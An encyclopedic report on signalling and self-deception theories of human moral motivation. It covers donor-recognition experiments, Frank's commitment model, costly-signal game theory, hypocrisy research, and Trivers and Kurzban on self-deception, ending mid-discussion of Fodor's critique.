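# Signalling and Self-Deception Accounts of Moral Motivation

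## What the accounts set out to explain

Moral motivation is whatever moves a person to act on, or speak for, what they take to be right. Signalling and self-deception accounts are a loose family of theories from biology, economics, psychology and philosophy, according to which people feel and profess moral concern partly because it benefits them. It may win other people's trust, preserve a flattering self-image, or hide an aim that would look bad in the open. The main rival is the view that people often want fairness or the good of others for its own sake. The two camps agree about much of what people do but disagree about why. A telephone fundraising campaign at Yale University shows that knowing what people do settles little about why they do it.

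### A gift with the donor's name on it

Dwight Hall, a service club at Yale, phones alumni each year to raise money. For the 2007–08 campaign, Karlan and McConnell (2013), in *Hey Look at Me*, randomised the script that student callers read to 4,168 past donors. Every script included a request for $100. The researchers assigned a quarter of the donors a script with only this request. For the rest, callers were also to say that the club's newsletter lists donors by name. Depending on the script, they were to mention the "Friends" category for gifts of at least $100, the "Benefactors" category for gifts of at least $500, or both.

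Overall, 13% of the donors gave, and the average gift was $186. J-PAL's *Public Recognition and Fundraising in the United States*, a research network's summary of the trial, reports that mentioning the newsletter raised the chance of any gift by 2.7 percentage points and the chance of a gift large enough to get a name into print by 1.8 points. These figures imply that about 11% gave without the mention and a little under 14% with it, so roughly four in five of those who gave after hearing about the newsletter would have given anyway. One weakness in the design is that the callers knew which script they were reading, and Karlan and McConnell concede that they have no data to rule out that callers tried harder with the newsletter scripts.

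Suppose the effect is real. Why would the promise of a printed name bring in extra donors?

The gift may be an honest signal that the donor cares about the club, and the newsletter lets other alumni see it. Giving up $100 is easier for someone who wants the club to do well, so readers of the list learn something true about the donors and may reasonably trust them a little more.

A less flattering explanation is that the donor wants status, and the club's good works hide that motive. *More than just your name* (2024) points out that public gifts can make a donor look successful and wealthy as well as generous. Looking wealthy has nothing to do with caring about student service projects. The donor may know that status is the motive, or may sincerely believe that the money was all for the students.

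The most important audience may also be the donor. Suppose a student asks a past donor, who thinks of themselves as a supporter, whether they would like to become a "Friend". Saying no would conflict with that self-image, and seeing their name in print helps to confirm it.

The donor may instead want the club's projects to go ahead, and give publicly because other people may copy the gift. Karlan and McConnell contrast "Hey look at me, aren't I generous!" with "Hey look at me, follow my lead." They tested the distinction in a laboratory with 94 undergraduates, each of whom decided three times how to split $5 between themselves and a fund that fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. The experimenters wrote everyone's name and second gift on the blackboard, in some sessions before the third decision, so that the gifts could influence others, and in the rest after it. Students who had the chance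 to influence others gave $0.72 more in the second round, but the groups had differed from the start, and after an adjustment for first-round giving the gap shrank to a statistically insignificant $0.13.

The researchers concluded that social image is a central reason for giving in public. That is a fair reading, though an experiment with 94 subjects cannot rule out a modest wish to influence others. J-PAL goes further and takes the results as evidence that status, and not pure altruism, drives much charitable giving. But the laboratory experiment compared image with influence, not with altruism, and a person who has no interest in setting an example may still care about malaria. In the first round, with no prospect of recognition, the students gave away an average of $1.76 of their $5. Concern for people with malaria can explain those gifts, as can care for one's self-image or a wish to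 look good to the experimenters, but a wish to impress the other students cannot.

All four explanations therefore survive the evidence from Yale, and more than one of them may be true of the same donor.

### Function and motive

Some of the disagreement comes from confusing the function of a sentiment, such as compassion or guilt, with the motive of a person who acts on it. The function is the effect that caused the sentiment to evolve, or that caused people to learn it. The motive is what the person actually wants.

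Hunger is the standard illustration of the difference between a trait's evolved function and a person's motive. It evolved because animals that felt it ate, and so got the energy they needed. But a hungry person wants food. They may never have heard of calories, and may want a dish just as much after learning that it has hardly any. A cyclist who forces down a sugary gel during a race wants energy but has no appetite. We can't work out what either person wants from the function of hunger alone, so we need to know something about the person.

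The same goes for compassion. Suppose it evolved because people preferred compassionate partners, so its function is to attract partners. It does not follow that a woman who picks up a crying child wants partners. She may only want the child to stop crying. Nor does it follow that she is sincere, since natural selection could also have produced a desire for credit together with a sincere-sounding story about children. Inferring the motive from the function requires a further premise about how the mind carries out that function, and much of the argument between the accounts is about that premise. The word "really" causes confusion here, because "She really did it for her reputation" can mean either that reputation explains why humans have compassion or that she was thinking about her reputation. Evidence for the first is often presented as if it were evidence for the second.

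### The basic terms

An act is a signal when it conveys information about a quality that observers cannot see directly. The person need not intend to inform anybody, so even a blush can be a signal. A costly signal reveals a hidden quality because the act is usually easier for people who have that quality. An act that was equally hard for everyone would not reveal it. If a $500 gift were easy for rich alumni and hard for poor ones, regardless of how much they cared about the club, the list of Benefactors would signal wealth.

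Self-deception means holding a favourable belief because it is useful, while avoiding or discounting contrary information, or keeping it out of awareness. An employer who thinks he is fair and deliberately avoids finding out what his competitors pay is mildly self-deceived. *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) argues that the capacity evolved because it helps people deceive others.

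A self-image motive, which economists also call self-signalling, is the wish to see oneself as good, with oneself as the audience for one's acts. *It's not you (well, it is a bit you), it's me*, a study of online giving, splits warm glow, the satisfaction people get from the act of giving, into looking good to oneself and looking good to others. A self-image motive need not involve self-deception, since one way to see oneself as good is to behave well.

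Belief in belief, a notion from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, means thinking it good or required to believe something, and professing it, without expecting it to be true or acting as if it were. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Belief in belief*, the telltale sign is that the person already knows how a test would come out and has an excuse ready. For example, a company director may insist that honesty is always good for business, yet have a reason prepared for why a particular disclosure should wait.

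### From La Rochefoucauld to Alexander

The suspicion that virtue is self-love in disguise is much older than the vocabulary of signalling and self-deception. The French moralist La Rochefoucauld wrote in *Maxims* (1665) that our virtues are "most frequently but vices disguised", and that it is not always valour that makes men brave. He also called self-love the greatest of flatterers, which hints that the person most deceived by a show of virtue may be the one putting it on. His wording allows for exceptions, which some later writers did not.

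Bernard Mandeville, an Anglo-Dutch physician, turned the suspicion into a theory of where morality comes from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Mandeville* describes an essay in *The Fable of the Bees* (1714) in which he imagined early lawgivers who could not pay people to restrain their appetites, so they praised them instead. The lawgivers told those who put the public good first that they belonged to a higher class of beings, and compared the rest to animals. People then restrained themselves out of pride. Mandeville called such restraint counterfeit virtue. He thought real virtue required a victory over the passions, and someone whose pride overcomes their greed is still acting from a passion.

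His critics asked how the first lawgivers could have known all this. In a second volume (1729) he relied much less on lawgivers and described a slow growth of manners over many generations. Two ideas in that volume matter for the modern accounts. First, he proposed an instinct of "self-liking", which makes everyone value themselves above their real worth. He thought people half know they do this and feel uneasy about it, so they seek a good reputation to support their good opinion of themselves. Second, he observed that people learn politeness by imitation, without understanding its social function or even their own motives for practising it. This observation is close to the distinction between function and motive, and he made it about 130 years before Darwin published a theory of natural selection that could underpin that distinction.

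In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant remarked that experience can never establish with complete certainty a single case of a person acting purely from duty. Even when people examine themselves as hard as they can and find no motive other than duty strong enough to explain a sacrifice, a secret impulse of self-love may have played a part, and people like to credit themselves with the nobler motive. Kant did not conclude that nobody acts from duty. His remark is also a problem for confident cynics, since a motive hidden from the person who has it is not obviously clearer to an observer.

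The modern accounts begin with biology. Trivers (1971), in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism*, asked how natural selection could favour helping a stranger at a cost to oneself. His answer was that help pays when the cost is small, the benefit to the other is large, and the other returns it later. People can gain by cheating in such an arrangement, and Trivers proposed that a set of moral feelings evolved to regulate it: gratitude, sympathy, trust, indignation at cheats, some aspects of guilt, and some forms of hypocrisy. He described models like his as taking the altruism out of altruism, but he meant altruism in the biological sense, a net loss in reproductive success. The model still relies on sympathy in the ordinary sense, a feeling for someone else's trouble.

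Five years later, in his foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Trivers added self-deception. If animals deceive one another, he reasoned, selection will favour those that can spot deceit. That in turn will favour deceivers who are unaware of some of their own motives, because they do not give themselves away. In *Deceit and Self-Deception* (Trivers 2006), he says that shifty eyes and a change in the voice give liars away, and that a liar who does not know he is lying shows neither.

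Reciprocity between two people cannot explain why people help someone who will never be able to repay them. Richard Alexander, a zoologist at the University of Michigan, had noted in an earlier article that morality seems to imply self-sacrifice, even though many moral acts require none. In *The Biology of Moral Systems* (1987), he argued that the reward for a good deed often comes from third parties, which biologists call indirect reciprocity. *The moral consequences of social selection* describes how this works among nomadic foragers, who help a band member in dire need on the assumption that others in the band will one day do the same for them. Indirect reciprocity makes reputation central to moral life, because third parties can reward only what they see or hear about, and it gives an evolutionary reason to expect something like the result at Dwight Hall.

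### The contrast with psychological egoism

Readers often take all these writers to be saying that everyone is selfish. This claim, called psychological egoism, holds that all of a person's motives ultimately aim at that person's own good. Mandeville held something like it in his first volume. He granted that anyone would snatch a baby from the edge of a fire, but argued that the rescuer does so to avoid the pain of watching it fall.

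Joseph Butler, an English clergyman writing in the 1720s, replied that people do not use words this way. Pity is satisfied only if the other person is better off, which makes it an unselfish passion. Francis Hutcheson, David Hume and Adam Smith made similar objections. The example of the baby also shows a methodological problem with egoism. Whatever the bystander does, the egoist can name a pain avoided or a pleasure gained, so no observation counts against the theory, and it gives no reason to expect one kind of conduct over another.

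The signalling and self-deception accounts are mostly narrower than egoism, and some contradict it. If a costly signal of care works because it is easier for caring people to send, some people must care. Trivers held that each individual has both altruistic and cheating tendencies. Even the hidden-motive reading, this report's term for the claim that moral concern covers a selfish aim still active in the person, need only be true of many acts. Unlike egoism, it also makes a prediction that could prove false. If the aim is to impress, conduct should change when there is nobody to impress. Self-image accounts are harder to classify, because whether it is selfish to want to be a good person, and to see that one is, depends largely on whether the person would settle for only appearing good.

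### Where the positions part

Each main position treats a different explanation of the Yale gifts as the typical one. Defenders of the honest-signal account think the gifts reveal a real disposition, while holders of the hidden-motive reading think the donors were seeking status. Self-image theorists think donors gave mostly to reassure themselves. On the genuine-concern view, donors wanted the club's work to continue, whatever part evolution or upbringing played in forming that desire. Belief in belief applies better to an alumnus who tells the caller how much the club matters but decides every year that it is a bad time to give.

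Of the three questions that divide the accounts, experiments can most directly test whether people's conduct depends on having an audience. A hidden bid for status ought to depend on being seen, whereas concern for the recipients ought to respond to their needs, and a self-image motive should persist when nobody is watching. The results so far do not fully support either cynics or their opponents. *Anonymity in Giving in a Natural Context* reports that when thirty Dutch churches replaced closed collection bags with open baskets, so that people could see what their neighbours gave, gifts to outside causes rose by 10% and then drifted back, while gifts to internal causes did not change.

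Experiments will not settle whether the origin of a motive discredits it. Suppose everyone agreed that compassion spread because it benefited the people who felt it. Some would take that as a reason to distrust compassion, or the moral beliefs that go with it, an inference known as a debunking argument. Others would answer that hunger spread for the same reason, and that nobody thinks less of eating because of it.

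The remaining question is which of a person's motives count as their values. A donor may want the club to flourish and also want to see their name in the newsletter, and may be ready to defend only one of these wants if asked. Their readiness to defend it does not show that it is the one that is truly theirs, because people defend what sounds good. If the self-deception theorists are right, the defence may also help conceal the other want.

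## Moral sentiment as an honest signal of trustworthiness

The honest-signal account takes guilt, loyalty and outrage at face value more than related accounts do, and holds that people have these feelings because they show others whom to trust. Most worthwhile projects need a partner, and people look for partners who will not cheat them. Someone who cares about treating others fairly is a safer partner than someone who is waiting for a good opportunity to steal, so caring is an advantage if other people can recognise it. But a thief also gains from looking honest, so the account has to explain why looking honest is harder for a thief than for an honest person.

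### Guilt and anger as commitments

Robert Frank, an economist at Cornell University, gave the best-known explanation in *Passions within Reason* (1988). It starts from the commitment problem, in which people would do better if they could bind themselves now to act against their later interests. Suppose a landlord moving abroad needs someone to collect rents in cash and has no way to check the accounts. Any applicant can promise to be honest, but once the landlord has gone, a calculating rent collector has no reason to keep the promise. The landlord foresees this and hires nobody, so both the landlord and the applicant lose out. An applicant who would feel too guilty to steal solves the problem, provided the landlord can recognise such a person.

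Frank proposed that emotions bind people to their commitments. As Collins (2012) explains in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, guilt holds people back from cheating when it would benefit them, and anger drives them to punish a cheat even when doing so does them more harm than good. A person with a known temper is therefore a poor target. But the same temper can be ruinous in a particular case. According to an essay in Prospect, Frank opened his book with a massacre of McCoys by Hatfields, two feuding American families, which led only to more revenge.

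A calculating person can't simply act guilty, because some signs of emotion are hard to produce or suppress at will. Frank (1987) gave the example of blushing in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*. A blush may expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but a reputation for blushing is a great advantage in situations that require trust.

In a later essay, *Ruthless Self-Interest Is Not a Good Business Strategy*, Frank asks readers to imagine that they have sold their car, gone to a concert and lost an envelope holding $10,000 in cash, with their name and address on the front. He then asks whether they can think of anyone outside their family who would certainly return it. Most people can, usually an old friend. They would never find out if the friend kept such an envelope, so their confidence must rest on a judgement of character. Frank adds that few executives would give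 a position of trust to someone they expected to keep the money.

The friend can't be returning the money to protect a reputation, since keeping it wouldn't damage one. Frank says explicitly that the people he has in mind value doing the right thing for its own sake. A review of his book in The New York Review of Books pointed to a paradox in the idea that people do better for themselves by acting on their feelings than by calculating. The paradox disappears once we separate function from motive, since the trust that makes honesty advantageous goes to people who would be honest without it.

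### Can people recognise a cheat?

Frank's theory works only if people are reasonably good judges of character. In 1993 he and two colleagues tested this with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, combined that experiment with two replications by other teams and three of their own. In all six, students talked for 10 to 30 minutes, knowing that the game was coming, and then predicted what their partners would do. The odds that a student predicted cooperation were 2.2 times as high for partners who cooperated as for partners who defected (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 3.6). For example, students who expected cooperation from 60% of the defectors would expect it from about 77% of the cooperators. This is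 better than guessing, but people with this accuracy would still trust many defectors, and one of the six studies found no accuracy.

Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), however, found in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers* that ten minutes of conversation did not enable students to tell who would defect. The 105 students talked in groups of three and learned about the game only afterwards. They cooperated in two thirds of their decisions. Crossed arms, leaning back, and touching the hands or face, which earlier research had linked to untrustworthiness, did not predict defection either.

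The two sets of results are compatible. When students know that a game is coming, they can make promises and judge whether their partners' promises are sincere, but small talk gives them little chance to do so. Neither design closely resembles Frank's example, in which people judge an old friend. In one of the replications that Sparks and colleagues reanalysed, the few participants who already knew each other predicted perfectly, but in one of Sparks and colleagues' own studies, acquaintances did no better than chance. The evidence supports a modest ability to spot people who are about to break a promise, but it does not show that people can tell who would return the envelope in Frank's example.

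The account also faces a theoretical problem, because if blushes and warm smiles win trust, natural selection should favour anyone who can produce them without the feelings behind them. Biologists call a visible mark by which cooperators recognise each other a "green beard", and the worry is that cheats will evolve a false one. Manson and colleagues point out that making the display harder for cheats does not remove the problem, because any mutation that made it easy for them would spread. They allow, however, that an arms race between cheats and sceptical observers could leave a population with frequent cooperation and occasional exploitation. *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* defends Frank by separating his claims about emotions and their outward signs from his evolutionary model, so that the claims can hold even if the model fails. *Emotions as strategic signals*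 is more critical. It links his theory to the philosopher David Gauthier's "constrained maximization", roughly the idea that a rational person will keep an agreement with others who are disposed to do the same, and holds that critics have refuted that idea.

### A model in which some cheats get through

A costly signal can work even if some cheats can send it. *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) uses this point to explain why people give something up to punish someone who has wronged a stranger.

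Their model has two roles, a Signaller and a Chooser. Some Signallers are trustworthy types, who earn most by cooperating when someone trusts them, and the others are exploitative types, who earn most by defecting. The Chooser wants a trustworthy partner but cannot see the Signaller's type, only whether the Signaller has sent a costly signal, such as punishing a cheat. On each occasion, the cost of signalling is either small (less than the benefit of becoming a partner) or large (more than that benefit). If Choosers accept only people who signal, Signallers gain by signalling when the cost is small and lose by it when the cost is large. The key assumption is that trustworthy types face small costs more often than exploitative types.

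To work out what the Chooser should do, let *q* be the share of trustworthy people, *G* the Chooser's gain from a trustworthy partner and *L* the loss from an exploitative one. Accepting a random stranger has an expected gain of *b* = *qG* and an expected loss of *c* = (1 − *q*)*L*. Let *t* be the probability that a trustworthy person faces a small cost, and *e* the same probability for an exploitative person.

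Accepting a person who signals is worthwhile when *bt* > *ce*, which we can rewrite as

*t* / *e* > *c* / *b*.

Rejecting a person who does not signal is worthwhile when *b*(1 − *t*) < *c*(1 − *e*), or

(1 − *e*) / (1 − *t*) > *b* / *c*.

The left-hand sides are likelihood ratios, which measure how strongly a small cost indicates a trustworthy person and a large cost indicates an exploitative one. When both conditions hold, nobody gains by changing strategy, so signalling is an equilibrium.

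Here is an invented example. One person in three is trustworthy, a good partner gains the Chooser 1 and a bad one loses 1, so *c*/*b* = 2. Small costs fall on 40% of trustworthy people and 10% of exploitative people. The likelihood ratio for small costs is 4, which is more than 2, and the ratio for large costs is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, which is more than 1/2. In a group of 30 people, the numbers come out like this:

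| | Trustworthy | Exploitative | Probability of being trustworthy | Chooser's expected payoff from accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signals | 4 | 2 | 2/3 | +1/3 |
| Does not signal | 6 | 18 | 1/4 | −1/2 |
| Anyone, at random | 10 | 20 | 1/3 | −1/3 |

Without signals, Choosers would do best to trust nobody, but signals let them trust six people and gain overall. The signal is honest only on average, since a third of the people who send it are exploitative. Choosers also turn away everyone who doesn't send it, including six of the ten trustworthy people.

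Signalling can also break down when more of the population is trustworthy. Suppose two thirds of the 30 people were trustworthy and nothing else changed. Twelve trustworthy and nine exploitative people would not signal, so even someone who did not signal would be worth accepting. Choosers would then accept everybody, and nobody would have a reason to signal.

Jordan and colleagues give two reasons why trustworthy people should lose less by punishing. First, punishment deters later harm to others, and whatever makes it profitable for a person to be trustworthy, such as grateful victims or leaders who reward cooperation, also rewards that person for preventing harm. Second, trustworthy people attract more partners, who can protect them if the culprit retaliates. Both reasons are plausible, but they are assumptions about social life, and the model depends on them. The model doesn't require trustworthy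 people to have a conscience, only that cooperating is their most profitable strategy. Jordan and colleagues separately claim that punishers need not be trying to signal anything and may act out of moral outrage. They also expect the habit of punishing to carry over into anonymous settings, where it cannot win anyone's trust.

#### When a better signal is available

A less obvious prediction of the model is that people will punish less when they can also help the victim directly, because choosers will look for helpers and ignore punishment. Helping ought to be the more informative signal, since helping and being trustworthy both involve giving something up to benefit someone else. Suppose, continuing the invented example, that helping is a small sacrifice for 80% of trustworthy people and 10% of exploitative people, regardless of how large a sacrifice punishing is for them. Someone who punishes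 but doesn't help then has only a 31% chance of being trustworthy, down from 67% when helping was impossible. Someone who helps but doesn't punish has a 73% chance.

Jordan and colleagues tested this online with about 1,200 pairs of participants. The Signaller first had a chance to share money with someone, to pay to punish someone who had refused to share money with a third person, or to do both with different people. The Chooser then decided how much money to send the Signaller, depending on what the Signaller had done. The experimenters tripled the money, and the Signaller decided how much to return.

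When punishing was the only option, Choosers sent 16 percentage points more to Signallers who punished than to those who did not. This trust was justified, since punishers returned 8 points more. When Signallers could also help, the share who punished fell from 41% to 30%. After adjustment for helping, Choosers sent punishers only 4 points more, and punishers returned no more than non-punishers. Helping signalled trustworthiness whether or not Signallers could also punish, and about four in five helped in each condition. Choosers sent helpers 39 points more when helping was the only option and 37 points more when punishing was also possible, and helpers returned 25 and 22 points more, respectively.

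The chance to punish did not reduce helping, which is some evidence against the idea that people who had already helped saw less need to punish because they felt they had done enough. A second experiment bears on whether Choosers sent money to punishers out of fear. Jordan and colleagues had some Choosers play a game in which the Signaller could reject a stingy offer and leave both with nothing. A vengeful reputation should be worth more in that game, but Choosers offered punishers only 3 points more.

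The experiment does not test the assumption about costs, because the researchers did not vary what it cost different people to punish or to be trustworthy. They relied instead on the inclinations participants brought from daily life. The results show that people treat punishment as a sign of trustworthiness when they have no better evidence, and that punishers are in fact more trustworthy, but not why they are.

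Helping may also convey something narrower than good character. *Cooperating to show that you care* models helping as a signal of "fitness interdependence", meaning that the helper has a stake in the recipient's welfare. The recipient then has good reason to trust the helper, but a bystander may not.

### Why people distrust those who calculate

People care about how a partner decides to help, not just whether they do. We warm to a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper, and feel a little wary of one who first asks how many pages it has. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015) set out to explain this with a game in *Cooperate without looking*.

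In each round, one player, the helper, receives a sealed envelope containing the size of the temptation to defect. The temptation is usually low and occasionally high. The helper decides whether to look inside, and then whether to cooperate. The partner sees both decisions and either ends the relationship or continues it, in which case there is another round with probability *w*. Defection harms the partner so much that the partner would rather not deal with someone who cooperates only when the temptation is low.

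Suppose the partner will leave as soon as the helper looks. A helper who never looks and always cooperates earns *a* per round, which adds up to an expected *a*/(1 − *w*) over the relationship. A helper who looks has ended the relationship anyway, and may as well defect and take whatever the envelope holds. If the low temptation is worth *l* and has probability *p*, and the high one is worth *h*, cooperating without looking is an equilibrium when

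*a* / (1 − *w*) ≥ *pl* + (1 − *p*)*h*.

The relationship has to be worth at least the average temptation. The condition is stricter if the partner tolerates looking and leaves only after a defection, because the helper can then wait for a high temptation and take it. In that case, the relationship has to be worth at least the high temptation, *h*.

Suppose *a* is 1 and *w* is 0.8, so that the relationship is worth 5. The temptation is worth 2 nine times out of ten and 20 the rest of the time, which averages 3.8. A helper who doesn't look will keep cooperating, because 5 is more than 3.8. A helper who looks will cooperate only until the temptation is worth 20, which exceeds 5, so the partner has good reason to insist that the helper not look.

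People don't have to work out this reasoning to act in line with it. Hoffman and colleagues simulated populations in which successful strategies spread, as they do through evolution or imitation, and cooperation without looking often took hold when the condition was met. A population in which helpers always defect and partners always leave is also stable, so the model shows that uncalculating cooperation can last, but not that it must arise.

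They present this as a reason to think that authentic altruism is possible. People who attend only to the good of others win more trust, which can outweigh the risk that they will one day lose a lot by it. The same reasoning explains why close friends do not keep track of favours, and why voters distrust a politician who takes up a cause once it is popular. It also explains why we don't mind calculation in some relationships. If a business partner would lose far more by ending the partnership than by passing up any likely temptation, it doesn't matter whether they calculate.

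Frank has a similar theory of love, but he assumes that a person who is in love today cannot defect tomorrow. Critics replied that evolution could produce people who love today and leave tomorrow. Hoffman and colleagues need only assume that people cannot hide that they are weighing the downsides. They think this is more realistic because calculation tends to show in a pause or in the questions a person asks.

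Some experiments support the claim that people value uncalculated kindness. Gambetta and Przepiorka (2014), in *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness*, had participants split money with someone before a trust game. A generous split won more trust when the person who made it had not known that a trust game would follow. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, found that people trust helpers more if they don't check the cost first. They also found that people are less likely to check when someone is watching, so not checking can be a performance and doesn't prove that a helper's motives are pure.

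The idea may not extend to punishment. Hoffman and colleagues describe anger as punishing without looking, and expect this to deter wrongdoers. But *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers* reports five experiments that confirmed the effect on trust only for helpers. Uncalculating anger might still deter wrongdoers, even if it does not seem to make bystanders trust the punisher more.

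Hoffman and colleagues apply their model to moral taboos, such as a ban on euthanasia, and argue that people who refuse even to consider the trade-off gain trust while society as a whole is worse off. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* generalises the point with a model in which people contribute to a common project and observers then decide whether to trust them. Whether the signalling is an equilibrium depends on whether people who are willing to make the sacrifice needed to contribute are also willing to make the sacrifice needed to repay trust. It does not depend on the size of the public benefit, so the result holds even if the contribution does no good at all, as with some displays of loyalty. A moral sentiment could therefore be sincere, and an accurate sign of trustworthiness, without being a good guide to what helps anyone.

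### Moral virtue in courtship

Choosing a mate is a form of partner choice with unusually high stakes. In *Sexual Selection for Moral Virtues* (2007), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller developed Darwin's suggestion that people's moral qualities evolved partly because they are attractive. He argued that kindness, fidelity, magnanimity and heroism may have evolved in both sexes because men and women both chose partners who displayed them.

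Miller thought these virtues could advertise several things. A man who is patient with someone else's children may well be patient with his own. But a virtue can also advertise good genes. Someone who dives into a river to save a stranger shows strength and health, but may still be selfish at home. The list of Benefactors at Yale is weak evidence of trustworthiness for the same reason. The mate-choice theory therefore supports the honest-signal account of *trustworthiness* only for virtues that predict how a person will treat a partner or a child.

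Miller's theory is also hard to test separately from ordinary partner choice. A preference for kindness in a lover fits his theory, but people want kindness in friends and business partners too, so ordinary partner choice could have produced the same preference. Stronger evidence would be a virtue that people display mainly in courtship, or value much more in a mate than in a friend.

### Cheap talk and the price of hypocrisy

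Punishing a cheat costs money or carries a risk, but anyone can say that cheating is wrong. Much of what people call virtue signalling is talk of this kind. If it is as easy for cheats as for everyone else, then under the costly-signal model listeners have no reason to believe it. In Gambetta and Przepiorka's experiment, for example, participants who had split money ungenerously lied about it when they could, and then betrayed the people who trusted them.

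Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, found that people who condemn a misdeed seem morally good, and that condemnation is a more convincing sign of good behaviour than a direct claim to behave well. They proposed that people dislike hypocrites for sending a false signal about their own conduct when they condemn others. Participants did judge hypocrites more harshly than people who lied outright about their behaviour.

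The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* lists inconsistency, weak self-control and knowingly doing wrong as other possible reasons to dislike a hypocrite. To separate these from deception, the researchers described "honest hypocrites", who condemn an act and admit that they sometimes do it themselves. An honest hypocrite is as inconsistent as an ordinary one and also knows that the act is wrong, but misleads nobody. According to ZME Science (2017), Jordan found it striking how far participants forgave honest hypocrites. Participants judged them no more harshly than people who did the same thing and said nothing about it.

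These results suggest an answer to the objection about cheap talk. Condemning others is easy, but it exposes speakers to a later penalty if they do what they condemn. Suppose, with invented figures, that condemning theft improves a speaker's reputation by 1 and that exposure as a hypocrite lowers it by 5. An honest speaker risks almost nothing. A thief with a 30% chance of exposure faces an expected loss of 1.5 and does better to keep quiet. At a 10% chance the expected loss is only 0.5, and the thief gains by joining in. Moral talk is therefore much better evidence of trustworthiness in a village or an office, where people can compare what their neighbours say with what they do, than among strangers.

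The penalty for hypocrisy does not always make people more candid. Huppert, Herzog, Landy and Levine studied people who admit that lying is sometimes acceptable. Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they conclude that this admission hurts a speaker more than hypocrisy does. People who think a few lies are justified may therefore do better to condemn all lies and risk being exposed as hypocrites.

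A threat of exposure also deters only people who see that it applies to them. An employee who pads his expenses but thinks of it as making up for unpaid overtime can condemn theft with complete conviction and no fear of being a hypocrite.

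## Self-deception as a way of hiding selfish motives

On the hidden-motive reading, the employee who pads his expenses and sincerely condemns theft is a typical case. He has a selfish aim that affects what he does, but he doesn't notice it. Defenders of this reading think human minds often work this way, because people who are unaware of their selfish aims are better at hiding them.

People who cheat but sincerely believe they are honest are a problem for Frank's view that cheats have trouble looking honest, because they have no guilt to suppress. The more common such people are, the less observers can learn about someone's aims from a sincere manner.

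### Why a liar might do better to believe the lie

Suppose a homeowner speaks at a planning meeting against a new block of flats. She says the building would destroy a pond where newts breed, but she actually opposes it because it would lower the price of her house. If she knows this is her motive, she has to lie. Von Hippel and Trivers describe three drawbacks of lying that she would avoid by believing her own story.

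She may give herself away, as Trivers had already pointed out, and trying to hide her nerves may only make her look stiff.

She also has to think harder than an honest speaker. She must avoid mentioning house prices, remember what she has already told the neighbours, and pretend to care about newts while people watch her. The effort is tiring, and it can show in pauses and short, simple sentences.

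Finally, people punish liars more harshly than those who mislead them without meaning to. If a neighbour discovers that she rang an estate agent about the flats before she mentioned the pond, she will be in disgrace.

Suppose winning over the meeting is worth 10 to her. If she lies, she has a 30% chance of exposure, which carries a penalty of 20, and the mental effort of lying subtracts 1. Her expected payoff is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 − 1 = 0. If she believes her story, the chance of exposure falls to 20% and the penalty to 10, so her expected payoff is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. She is therefore better off believing the story unless the false belief harms her by more than 6 in some other way. A false belief about what her house would sell for could easily do that, but a false belief about how much she cares for newts does her almost no harm. On this reasoning, people's own motives are a likely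 subject for self-deception.

Von Hippel and Trivers think self-deception also helps people when they are not telling any particular lie. People who overrate themselves show more confidence than is warranted, and confidence impresses others.

One objection is that people are poor at catching liars, so liars gain little by deceiving themselves. Across many laboratory studies, observers told lies from truths about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Von Hippel and Trivers reply that these experiments underestimate the danger, since the observers are usually strangers who cannot ask questions and the liars have little to lose. The homeowner's neighbours know her, can question her and will still be there next year. This reply is reasonable, but it means the size of the first advantage in ordinary life is largely a guess.

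The arms race between cheats and sceptical observers applies here too. If sincere people often mislead listeners, listeners should come to rely on other evidence, such as whether the speaker owns a house next to the site. The theory therefore works only if self-deceivers can still mislead their audience at least some of the time.

### The press secretary

Robert Kurzban, an evolutionary psychologist, gave the idea a different form in *Why Everyone (Else) Is a Hypocrite* (2011). He holds that the mind is a collection of specialised systems, or modules, which share only some of their information. One part explains the person to others, and Kurzban compares it to a president's press secretary, whose job is to make the government look good. Ignorance is sometimes an advantage in that job, because a press secretary who doesn't know about a bribe can deny it sincerely. Similarly, the part of the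 homeowner's mind that prepares her speech may have plenty of information about newts but none about why she started looking into them.

Kurzban explains hypocrisy along the same lines. He argues that the mental systems that lead people to condemn others are separate from those that guide their own behaviour, so a person can condemn an act and later do it without noticing a conflict.

The best-known evidence for an uninformed spokesman comes from patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. In one experiment, researchers showed a snowy scene to a patient's right hemisphere and a chicken's foot to his left, which controls speech. With his left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, he picked out a picture of a shovel. Asked why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. He evidently had no idea that the snow had influenced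 him. The experiment shows that people can sincerely give a false account of their own choices. But it does not show that they are unaware of their real reasons because this makes them look better, since the patient had nothing to hide and his explanation was no more flattering than the truth.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who had done much to make modules respectable in psychology, attacked Kurzban's book in the London Review of Books. He accepted that some systems, such as those that judge the length of a line, work without regard to what the person believes. A line in an optical illusion still looks longer after we have measured it. But he denied that the whole mind is like this. Someone who believes two things will usually believe both together and act on the combination. Fodor thought a bundle of modules could not do this without something in charge. He added that modules did not make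 Kurzban's account any simpler, since a person who likes coffee but not with wine, and wine but not at breakfast, would need a new module for every such combination.

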